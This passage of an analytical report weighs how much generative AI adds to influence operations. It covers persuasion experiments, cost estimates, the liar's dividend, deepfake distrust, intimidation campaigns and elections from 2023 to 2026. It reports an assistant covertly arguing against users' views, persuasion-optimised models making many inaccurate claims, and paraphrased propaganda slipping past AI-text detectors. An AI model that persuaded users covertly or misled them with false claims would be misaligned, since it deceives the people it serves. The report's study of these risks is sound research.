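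The clearest advantage of paraphrasing was that leading AI-text detectors failed to recognise the paraphrased posts. These posts may therefore stay online longer, even if each one persuades no better than a copy.

A covert post also has to pass as human. In their British study of election disinformation, Williams and colleagues showed AI and human content to 2,340 people. For most models released since 2022, participants mistook the AI content for human writing more than half the time. This removes one obstacle to using AI covertly, but a post that seems human may still not persuade anyone.

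### Conversations with chatbots

The largest experiments study open argument with a chatbot, not covert propaganda. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults. Each discussed political issues, drawn from a set of 707, with one of 19 models, the most advanced of which were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 beta. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

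Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same model. Conversation was 2.9 points more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5, which implies an effect of about 10 points for a conversation and 7 for a message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it measures how much an operator gains by having a model converse rather than write a message, but not how much the operator gains by using a model instead of people.

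Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with information. Prompting them to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the prompt told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added just 0.4 points. The researchers also trained a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

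The more persuasive settings were often less accurate. Across all conversations, the researchers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

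False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy still matters for an estimate of harm, because people can end up believing several false claims even if their opinion doesn't change, and a study that measures only opinions will miss this.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments on voters, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 people in the United States talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, knowing that it would try to persuade them. Three rounds of messages moved support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. The researchers ran further experiments around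 the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The experiments in the three countries had more than 5,800 participants in total, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

The effect exceeded ten points among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. This matches evidence from ordinary campaigns, which also influence ballot measures more than presidential votes.

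Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with human advertisements only indirectly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that the advertising figures came from earlier studies with different participants and settings. Lin and colleagues used 12 models, none newer than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 beta. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o and found no clear benefit from interaction or tailored messages, so even the advantage of conversation over a plain message may depend on the model and the set-up.

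### Chatbots against human persuaders

A fair comparison tests the chatbot and the human content in the same experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,417 people across two surveys in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In the first, some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that colleges charge state residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In the second survey, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

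The chatbot in the first survey told some people it was human and others it was an AI, and was equally persuasive to both groups. An operator may need a fake human persona to start a conversation or keep an account open, but there was no sign in this survey that the persona makes the argument itself more convincing.

By August 2025, the chatbots had become more persuasive than a short human video. The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues reports a survey in which Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. AI added 6.8 points, or a third of its total effect. Part of the gain may come from longer conversations, since the chatbots typically wrote 614 words, compared with fewer than 300 in the 2025 surveys.

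People can be more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,923 British participants with either a human persuader or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They competed for bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the issues and researched them in advance.

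The table gives each group's effect on opinions, in points out of 100, and how much larger the models' effect was. The last column is the AI advantage divided by the models' total effect.

| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI advantage | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 64% |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 46% |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 44% |
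| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 36% |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 30% |

The models' effect hardly changes from row to row, but the share of it attributable to them falls from 64% to 30% as the human alternative improves. Few influence operations employ champion debaters, so the top row is probably closer to a typical operation. A worker arguing in a second language might be even less persuasive than the human alternative in that row.

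Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, which makes this experiment more relevant to covert personas than those with declared chatbots. But the models' usual style would not hide them well, because they answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the models write at the debaters' length and speed, participants found them more human-like, but their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. It then equalled that of the coached debaters, which was still about twice that of ordinary survey workers.

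The models' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people largely disappeared.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI's lasting contribution beyond human persuasion was about 1.5 points.

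Other experiments measured what people did. In the same paper, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a second round of giving 4.5 months later. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 asked people to sign real petitions. Compared with a neutral conversation, this raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. No human persuader took part, so these figures don't measure AI's marginal contribution.

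The petition studies also cast doubt on using opinions to predict behaviour. The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Arguing by giving information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. An operation that wants supporters to turn up at a protest, as in Houston in 2016, may therefore benefit from AI in ways that an opinion survey would miss.

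### The cost per persuaded voter

Operators of a persuasive chatbot have to recruit people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost in 2025 by running ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with a bot. They spent $199.74 on ads and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about five cents, for a total of $3.68 per conversation. In their tuition survey, about five people in 100 still supported the policy a month later because of the conversation. At that rate, each persuaded voter costs about $74 ($3.68 / 0.05). Paying people to take part cut this to between $48 and $53.

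For a conventional campaign, the researchers assumed that an online video advertisement costs five cents per view. The advertisement's effect in a survey was also about five percentage points, but survey participants have to watch it. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, which gave an effect of 0.05 points and a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

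They acknowledge that they did not apply such a discount to the chatbot. The next table treats both methods the same way. It also shows what would happen if the cost of finding a willing participant fell 90%, from $3.63 to 36 cents.

| Method | Cost per person | Full survey effect | 14% of it | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, at the 2025 cost | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |
| Chatbot, recruitment 90% cheaper | $0.41 | $8 | $59 | $820 |
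| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |

The original comparison set $74 for a conversation that keeps its full survey effect against $100 for an advertisement that keeps 1%. If both keep the same share, the advertisement is far cheaper, and it still costs an eighth as much after the fall in recruitment costs. A conversation might keep more of its effect than an advertisement, since anyone who replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention. To beat an advertisement at $100 per voter, a conversation would have to keep 74% of its survey effect at the 2025 cost, or 8% with cheaper recruitment.

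"Persuaded" here means that someone changed their stated view of one policy, which is easier to achieve than changing a vote. The number of people willing to chat is also limited. When the researchers offered $1 for a chat, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot more than one message.

An influence operation that already wants conversations would have to pay workers to hold them if it didn't use a chatbot. Suppose a worker earns $5.47 an hour, the midpoint in Musser's cost model, and handles one conversation at a time. A 14-minute conversation, the typical length in the experiment with debaters, then costs $1.28 in labour. If recruitment costs $3.63, the total is $4.91 with a worker and $3.68 with a model, a saving of 25%. If recruitment costs 36 cents, the totals are $1.64 and $0.41, a saving of 75%.

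AI therefore saves the most where conversations are easy to start. A persona already in a busy Telegram group can find people to talk to without advertisements, while a stranger sending unsolicited messages may need thousands of attempts.

### From surveys to ordinary use

Survey experiments guarantee that people see the message, give them a reason to read it, and usually measure their opinions minutes later. Outside a survey, people skip political content, hear opposing arguments, and forget what they read. People who volunteer for surveys may also be easier to engage. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 transcripts, paid survey participants were more willing to talk than people recruited through Meta advertisements.

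Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much an AI assistant can change people's political views during normal use. They built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota took part. After four weeks of normal use, the assistant began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the subject fitted the conversation, and it didn't tell users that it was trying to persuade them. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

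Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that just touches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In terms of votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21 points.

The tenfold gap arose partly because the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument. Among those who did, the effect was about 0.068, twice the overall figure but a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks are also weaker than a sustained argument, and the hidden messages about basic income typically totalled 54 words per conversation,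 compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect had also probably faded by the final survey.

Users were also slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. A more forceful assistant might have persuaded more people, but it would have been easier to detect.

The experiment tested covert persuasion by the owner of a product that people had chosen to use. A foreign operator with fake accounts does not control anyone's assistant and would have to earn the trust that the researchers built up over four weeks. However, a persona in a political forum does not have to wait for politics to come up. The experiment shows how far survey effects can shrink, but it had no human comparison, so it cannot show how much AI adds.

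If AI and human effects shrink by the same proportion, AI's share of the harm does not change. Suppose the effects of 12.9 points for AI and 8.3 for elite debaters both fell to a tenth. AI would still account for 36% of the harm, but its contribution would fall from 4.6 points to less than half a point. The share would fall too if AI's advantage depends on people reading long messages full of claims, because few people give a stranger online that much attention.

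Testing old models distorts the estimates in the opposite direction. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only matched the campaign advertisements that newer models beat a few months later. Improvements in models may matter less for short posts than for conversations. Williams and colleagues cite a comparison of 24 models in which the larger ones wrote only marginally more persuasive single messages.

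Not all operators have the best models. In a survey by Velez and colleagues, one conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations, while one with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, moved them by 0.56. A test of current covert propaganda should therefore include an open-weight model as well as the strongest commercial one. Researchers could start with the six Russian and Iranian articles from 2021, since Goldstein and colleagues have published their data and code.

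## Effects on trust, intimidation and public debate

Persuasion experiments measure whether people agree with a claim after reading it, so they miss harm that doesn't depend on agreement. If state agents frighten a dissident with 11,000 followers into silence, those followers lose a source even though none of them has changed their mind. If a court disregards a genuine video because the defence suggests that AI made it, voters may never hear of the video. An estimate that counted only changed votes and opinions would put both harms at zero. Researchers can measure these harms, but each needs its own outcome measure and its own comparison with what would have happened without AI.

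### The liar's dividend

Once people know that AI can fake a recording, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Donald Trump tried to benefit in this way when he falsely dismissed a compilation of his own gaffes as AI-generated.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) used five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether such claims work. The experiments used real scandals over offensive or embarrassing remarks by four former politicians, two from each party. Participants read about a remark, though in two of the experiments some watched it on video instead. Some then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a false claim of misinformation, which either played on uncertainty about what is true or accused the politician's opponents. The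 main outcome combined four questions about whether participants would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used video.

| Date | False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Plays on uncertainty | 0.19 | No clear effect |
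| February 2021 | Accuses opponents | 0.15 | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Plays on uncertainty | 0.24 | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Accuses opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The claims worked against text, but against video they failed in three of four cases. The one success against video may reflect growing awareness of deepfakes, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. It may also reflect timing, because the second experiment came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably stronger.

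Politicians accused newspapers of printing fake news long before generative AI, so the dividend on text scandals is weak evidence of harm from AI. Another of the experiments comes closer to a marginal comparison because it tested a claim of misinformation against both an apology and a plain denial, which politicians could always have issued. Claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the apology but by only 0.06 relative to the denial, and the latter difference could be due to chance.

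A newer test found a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Dade Phelan of Texas scored 4.39 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Robin Comey of Connecticut scored 4.07 and 3.01.

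A politician who apologises admits the scandal, so much of that gap may come from the damage done by apologising. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent or simply denied being drunk. Only about a sixth of the gain came from viewers being more inclined to think the clip was fake. The participants also knew little about the politicians, which probably made them easier to sway than voters at home.

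Courts offer a more direct measure. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying the audio was cloned. Such a claim can help the defence even if the judges reject it. Researchers could record how often lawyers challenge authentic recordings as fabricated, how often judges then disregard the recordings, and how long each challenge takes. If lawyers used to challenge 10 authentic recordings in every 100 and now challenge 25, AI could account for up to 15 of the 25, or 60%. The share would be smaller if lawyers had also become more suspicious for other reasons.

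### Distrust of true news

Deepfakes might also make people doubt everything they see, including news that nobody has disputed. The simplest measure of this harm is the share of true stories that people believe. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons in generative AI for news readers, instead measures truth discrimination, the ability to tell genuine news from false. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If a warning about deepfakes lowers belief in true stories from 70% to 60% and belief in false stories from 40% to 30%, truth discrimination stays the same, at 30 points. But if 95 of every 100 stories a person sees are true, that person will, on average, believe 9.5 fewer true stories and only 0.5 fewer false ones.

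*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, run with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes. Some had to pick out the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs, and the others had to say where real news photographs had been taken. The first group got 28% of the answers right and the second got 88%.

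The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations overall. In an earlier version of the paper, Campante and colleagues estimated the overall fall at 0.1 standard deviations. Trust in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by about 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Readers who took the AI quiz nevertheless visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions after five months. Their trust fell, but they seem to have concluded that a careful newspaper was worth more when other sources were getting worse. Whether the quiz appears harmful or beneficial therefore depends on whether a study measures trust or reading habits. The results come mostly from paying subscribers, who already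 trusted the newspaper. A follow-up survey of 1,683 different people in February 2026 also found no effect on concern, so that effect may not last or may not hold for other readers.

A warning may also fail to undo a deepfake's effect. According to *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), fake videos still influenced people who received a warning, even those who believed the warning.

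People often reject content for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2024 a news presenter posted a recording in which the Sudanese general al-Burhan seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Sudanese fact-checkers later found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments under the post and found that only 10.3% mentioned AI. Most commenters who distrusted the recording did so because the story clashed with their politics. They would probably have dismissed an inconvenient genuine recording too, even if AI fakes did not exist.

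### Harm from coverage of AI

The newspaper quiz created distrust by showing people how good the fakes are, without deceiving anybody. Press coverage could do the same on a larger scale. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cites research by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who found that alarmist talk about disinformation lowered Americans' satisfaction with democracy and increased support for restrictions on free speech. It also cites a 2020 study in which people who felt disinformed were less likely to follow COVID-19 guidance.

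Whether to attribute this harm to AI depends on the counterfactual. Without generative AI, nobody would warn about AI fakes, so the distrust is marginal harm for a government weighing the technology as a whole. But an estimate of what AI adds to influence operations should leave out most of this harm, because journalists would still warn about AI scams and hoaxes if no propagandist used AI. The same applies to the liar's dividend, because a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake as long as voters know that deepfakes exist.

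Alarmist coverage can also do more harm than accurate coverage would. If accurate warnings lowered belief in true news by two percentage points and exaggerated ones lowered it by five, the exaggeration would account for three points, which better journalism could prevent.

Attribution is harder when journalists are reacting to particular posts. For example, a small left-wing outlet offered $5,000 for proof of who had paid for AI-written posts supporting Linda Reynolds, the former Australian defence minister. Reynolds had to deny any involvement, and some people still seem convinced that she hired the bots. Thomas points out that the posts had an effect because they fooled no one.

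The harm would probably not have occurred without both the posts' stilted AI wording and the speculation by users and journalists. Nearly all of it is therefore attributable to each, and adding the two shares would count the same harm twice. The bots were probably commercial, so the case does not belong in an estimate of harm from influence operations.

### Intimidation

View counts are almost useless for measuring intimidation, because a threat may reach only the person it targets. Researchers need to know what the target did next, such as posting less, closing an account or moving house. They could count withdrawals and cancelled events among candidates, and resignations and requests for police protection among election officials.

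The ChatGPT user who was refused help with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi also asked for edits to reports on what Chinese police call "cyber special operations". OpenAI describes the effort as employing at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts. The reports listed more than 100 tactics for silencing critics in China and abroad. Operators claimed, for example, to have:

- spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone
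- provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies
- published personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website
- posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

OpenAI found online material that matched several of these claims. Posts announcing Jie's death spread in August 2023, and X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. But OpenAI could not confirm why X restricted the account, or whether anyone had posed as an immigration official.

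According to the reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up altogether. Staff have reason to exaggerate when reporting to superiors, and the X accounts of three of the main targets were still active at the end of November 2025. The harm could still be serious, because the operators combined online abuse with physical pressure. According to one report, officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives and then circulated photographs of the posters.

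AI did only part of this work. According to the reports, operators used AI, mostly open-weight models, for monitoring, profiling targets, translation, writing content and internal paperwork. In one case, they apparently backed up false complaints with AI-generated "screenshots", which they could also have made with an image editor. People could have done nearly all of these tasks without AI, but more slowly, so AI's main contribution may have been to let the same staff harass more people. Suppose 300 operators could harass 500 critics a year without AI and 600 with it. If each critic suffered equally, AI would account for a sixth of the harm.

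Researchers could estimate the harm by comparing how often targets posted before and after a campaign began, using similar dissidents whom the operators left alone as a comparison group. To separate out AI's share, they would also need data on campaigns run without AI, such as those from before the operators adopted it. Counting abusive posts could mislead, since one credible threat may do more harm than 1,000 insults that the target never reads.

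AI may add more to sexual harassment. The operators linked three dissidents to a sex scandal in posts that were often homophobic and pornographic. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Such images could be used to drive a candidate out of politics. OpenAI named no election officials among the targets, so its account is weak evidence about how AI affects them.

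### The UK set of 112 items

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined a wider range of harms in October 2026. Their report, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, covers 112 Full Fact fact-checks of content that AI had, or might have, made or altered. Full Fact was unequivocal that AI was involved in only 33 of these cases, and said it was almost certain in another 13.

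Fact-checkers asked whether each item created a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believed it to cause a particular kind of harm, and whether those people had the means and motive to act on it. To pass, an item also needed earlier research showing that similar claims had caused similar harm. The 46 items that passed had the potential to contribute to harm in eight fields. The table gives an example from each field, with an outcome researchers could measure.

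| Field | Example | Possible outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest and vigilante violence | Image of masked men with axes at a Birmingham hospital | Attacks and arrests |
| Serious abuse | Image of a Bondi Beach shooting victim having fake blood applied | Threats to the victim |
| Financial loss | Fake article promoting a trading platform through the financial expert Martin Lewis | Money lost |
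| Health | Deepfake of a public health expert promoting menopause supplements | Patients who stop effective treatment |
| Trust in the police | Image of officers kneeling before a group of Muslims | Willingness to report crimes |
| Climate policy | Fake announcement of a limit of two flights a year | Support for real climate policies |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Fake announcement that AI would scan every phone | Belief in related conspiracies |
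| Political attitudes | Fake videos of the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, announcing new fees | Trust in government and voting |

The other 66 items had little or no such potential. In 17, the falsehood hardly mattered. For example, one AI image showed Nicolás Maduro in American custody, but the United States really had detained him. Another 19 were about something inconsequential, such as a car that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires. Too few people believed another 24, and the audience for the remaining six could not or would not act on them.

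View counts were a poor guide to harm. More than half of the 22 items with at least a million views had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of the MP George Freeman defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament.

The set lacks comparable items made without AI, but they may already exist. Confirmed or suspected AI cases made up 24% of the fact-checks that Full Fact published in this period, which implies roughly 355 others. The same fact-checkers could apply the same test to these. If they found that 120 of the 355 (34%) had the potential for harm, compared with 41% of the AI items, the relative risk would be about 1.2 and the attributable fraction among the AI items about 18%.

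That figure would still need several corrections. Full Fact chooses claims partly because they might do harm, which could hide a real difference between the two groups. AI items may also cover different subjects, so researchers should match the groups by topic and date. They should also repeat the analysis with only the 33 certain cases, and exclude scams and jokes if they are studying influence operations.

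Even a matched comparison would not show what the creators would have done without AI. Someone who made a fake video of Starmer announcing a water levy could have written the same lie in a post. Dan (2025) compared the two forms in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, which presented fabricated scandals about politicians to 2,085 people. Fake videos did substantial damage to reputations, while text-only versions did not, and fact-checks reduced the damage. An operator without AI could also have edited a real video or hired an actor, so a full test would need to include those versions.

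## What the elections of 2023 to 2026 show

Most of the best-known examples of AI-made deception come from elections. An election's result doesn't show how people would have voted without a particular recording or network of fake accounts, though commentators often treat it as a test of whether the deception worked. No one measured how many votes AI changed in any of the following cases, but some of them still give useful limits on its effect or show that AI played a smaller part than is commonly believed.

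### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a journalist. Both quickly denied that it was real. It spread on social networks, by chain email and on Telegram channels that supported Šimečka's rival, Robert Fico. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of people heard it. Slovak media may not discuss election news in the last days before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Fico won, and some commentators wondered whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake.

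Much of the speculation rested on exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. But exit polls ask people how they have just voted, and the recording had appeared before anyone voted that day, so the polls should have picked up any votes it changed. The gap between the exit polls and the result is therefore evidence of polling error, not of persuasion. A likely cause, according to De Nadal and Jančárik's *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), is that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

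They list other reasons for Fico's victory. Pro-Russian websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, many voters were tired of supporting Ukraine, and only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government. Over half already believed false stories about election manipulation. Many Slovaks could therefore easily believe a recording about a rigged vote, but those most likely to believe it were probably the least likely to vote for Šimečka anyway.

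*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues the opposite, that the recording brought disenchanted voters to the polls for Fico. The paper acknowledges that its analysis is speculative, because the data to test the claim did not exist.

In the official results, Fico's party, Smer, finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. Each voter who switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer would have widened the gap by two, so the recording would have needed to switch about 74,000 voters to account for Smer's lead. That is implausible if tens of thousands heard it, although nobody can count the people who heard it in private messages. A much smaller effect could still have affected who governed, because Fico needed the nationalist party SNS for his majority, and SNS passed the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. There is no evidence that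 the recording won SNS any votes.

### The calm reading of 2024

In 2024 more than 60 countries held elections, and a vice president of the European Commission compared AI disinformation to an atomic bomb. *AI-pocalypse Now?*, by Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler, published by the Munich Security Conference (2024), covered the year up to September and found that AI had been less common and less effective in disinformation campaigns than most people had expected. Candidates in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used AI heavily, but mostly without trying to deceive. For instance, it let a jailed politician address supporters and let others speak in languages they did not know.

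Carr and Köhler suggested four reasons. New laws and company policies had made deceptive use harder, and campaign professionals feared for their reputations. Most voters had firm preferences, and most disinformation reached people who were already partisan. Operators were also already skilled at editing real videos and images, so they had little to gain by switching to AI.

Carr and Köhler compared election results with poll predictions and saw no clear sign that AI had swung an election. This test could detect only very large effects. Suppose that polling errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that AI moves the result by half a point wherever operators use it. A researcher would need about 570 elections with AI and 570 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

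The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, counted viral cases of AI disinformation in the same elections. It recorded 16 in the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, the institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. The low count is more informative than that lack of evidence, because nobody had a method that could have detected an effect on results.

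Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) is the fullest defence of the view that people overestimated AI's influence. It relies less on counts than on earlier research on persuasion, including the large advertising trials that found little or no effect on voters. Like other sceptics, Simon and Altay think demand for false content limits its effect more than supply does.

They also doubt that better fakes would matter much, because people judge a video largely by who shares it. A blurry clip from the BBC will have more influence than a perfect one from an unknown account, and AI cannot easily give a fake the BBC's reputation. They cite experiments in which GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the individual reader did not make them more so. A campaign would also need accurate data on each voter and would still have to pay to reach them. After the 2024 US election, the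 Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs reported that most campaign teams had used AI only for routine work such as drafting emails and managing events.

This argument supports the conclusion that the effect on national results in democracies is small, which is all that Simon and Altay claim. They exclude autocracies and accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available. The argument does not cover harms such as intimidation.

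### Romania's annulled vote

Carr and Köhler published their analysis before Romania's presidential election, the most dramatic case of 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been far behind in most polls, came first in the opening round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, and the authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the new one, held in May 2025.

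The court's ruling cites undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign. It does not identify any AI-made content that misled voters, though its wording makes it easy to list Romania as a case of AI interference. The intelligence documents that the president declassified two days before the ruling mainly describe other methods. About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, including almost 800 created in 2016 and hardly used since. One supporter paid TikTok users $381,000 to promote Georgescu. Romanian journalists later reported that another influencer campaign ended up helping him, and that the tax authority had traced it to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate.

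None of this required generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system uses machine learning, but it would have existed without text or image generators. Investigators may yet find that operators used a chatbot to write comments, but people could also have written or copied them. On the published evidence, the operation may have had a large effect even if generative AI added almost nothing to it. The size of that effect is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many votes Georgescu would have won without the accounts and the payments.

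### Replies to the calm reading

Critics have objected that researchers measured too little to be confident in their conclusions. De Nadal and Jančárik point out that many studies finding low exposure to misinformation cover only public platforms in a few countries. These studies leave out encrypted messaging apps, and their findings may not apply where few people trust the news, as in Slovakia. A small group of believers can also have a disproportionate influence on politics, as QAnon did in the United States. Even accounts of well-documented cases contain basic measurement errors. Carr and Köhler write that up to 25,000 people received the fake Biden robocall, but the FCC found that 9,581 calls were placed.

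This objection weakens any claim that AI had no effect, but it is not evidence that AI had a large effect. It applies equally to claims that AI decided an election.

Others argue that 2024 is a poor guide to later elections because the technology has improved. Linzer and Harper (2025) write in *Countdown to the Midterms* that generative AI did not cause the catastrophe some had feared, but that this "should not be mistaken for stability". Carr and Köhler made a similar point themselves, and expected AI companions that people trust to become a bigger danger than fake videos. Later experiments support part of this, since chatbots that only matched campaign advertisements in early 2025 were beating human persuaders a year later. But Simon and Altay's main point is about attention, which better models do not create. The eight-week test of a covertly persuasive assistant supports their point,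 since opinions barely moved.

The view that AI has done little harm to elections is weakest for smaller contests, where both sides have the least data. Simon and Altay rely mainly on national elections and on American trials of campaign advertising, but campaigns tend to have more effect on ballot measures than on presidential races. Local contests also have fewer voters, and fewer journalists to expose a fake. A false recording that reaches 5,000 people and changes one vote in 100 takes 50 votes from a candidate, which could decide a town council seat but would rarely decide a national election.

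### The Netherlands, 2025

A study of the Dutch election of October 2025 shows how a few AI posts can look more important than they are. The Dutch Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory found relatively few AI posts but reported that some deepfakes drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political content (summarised in Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026). The researchers called AI content highly effective, though they considered the election fundamentally fair.

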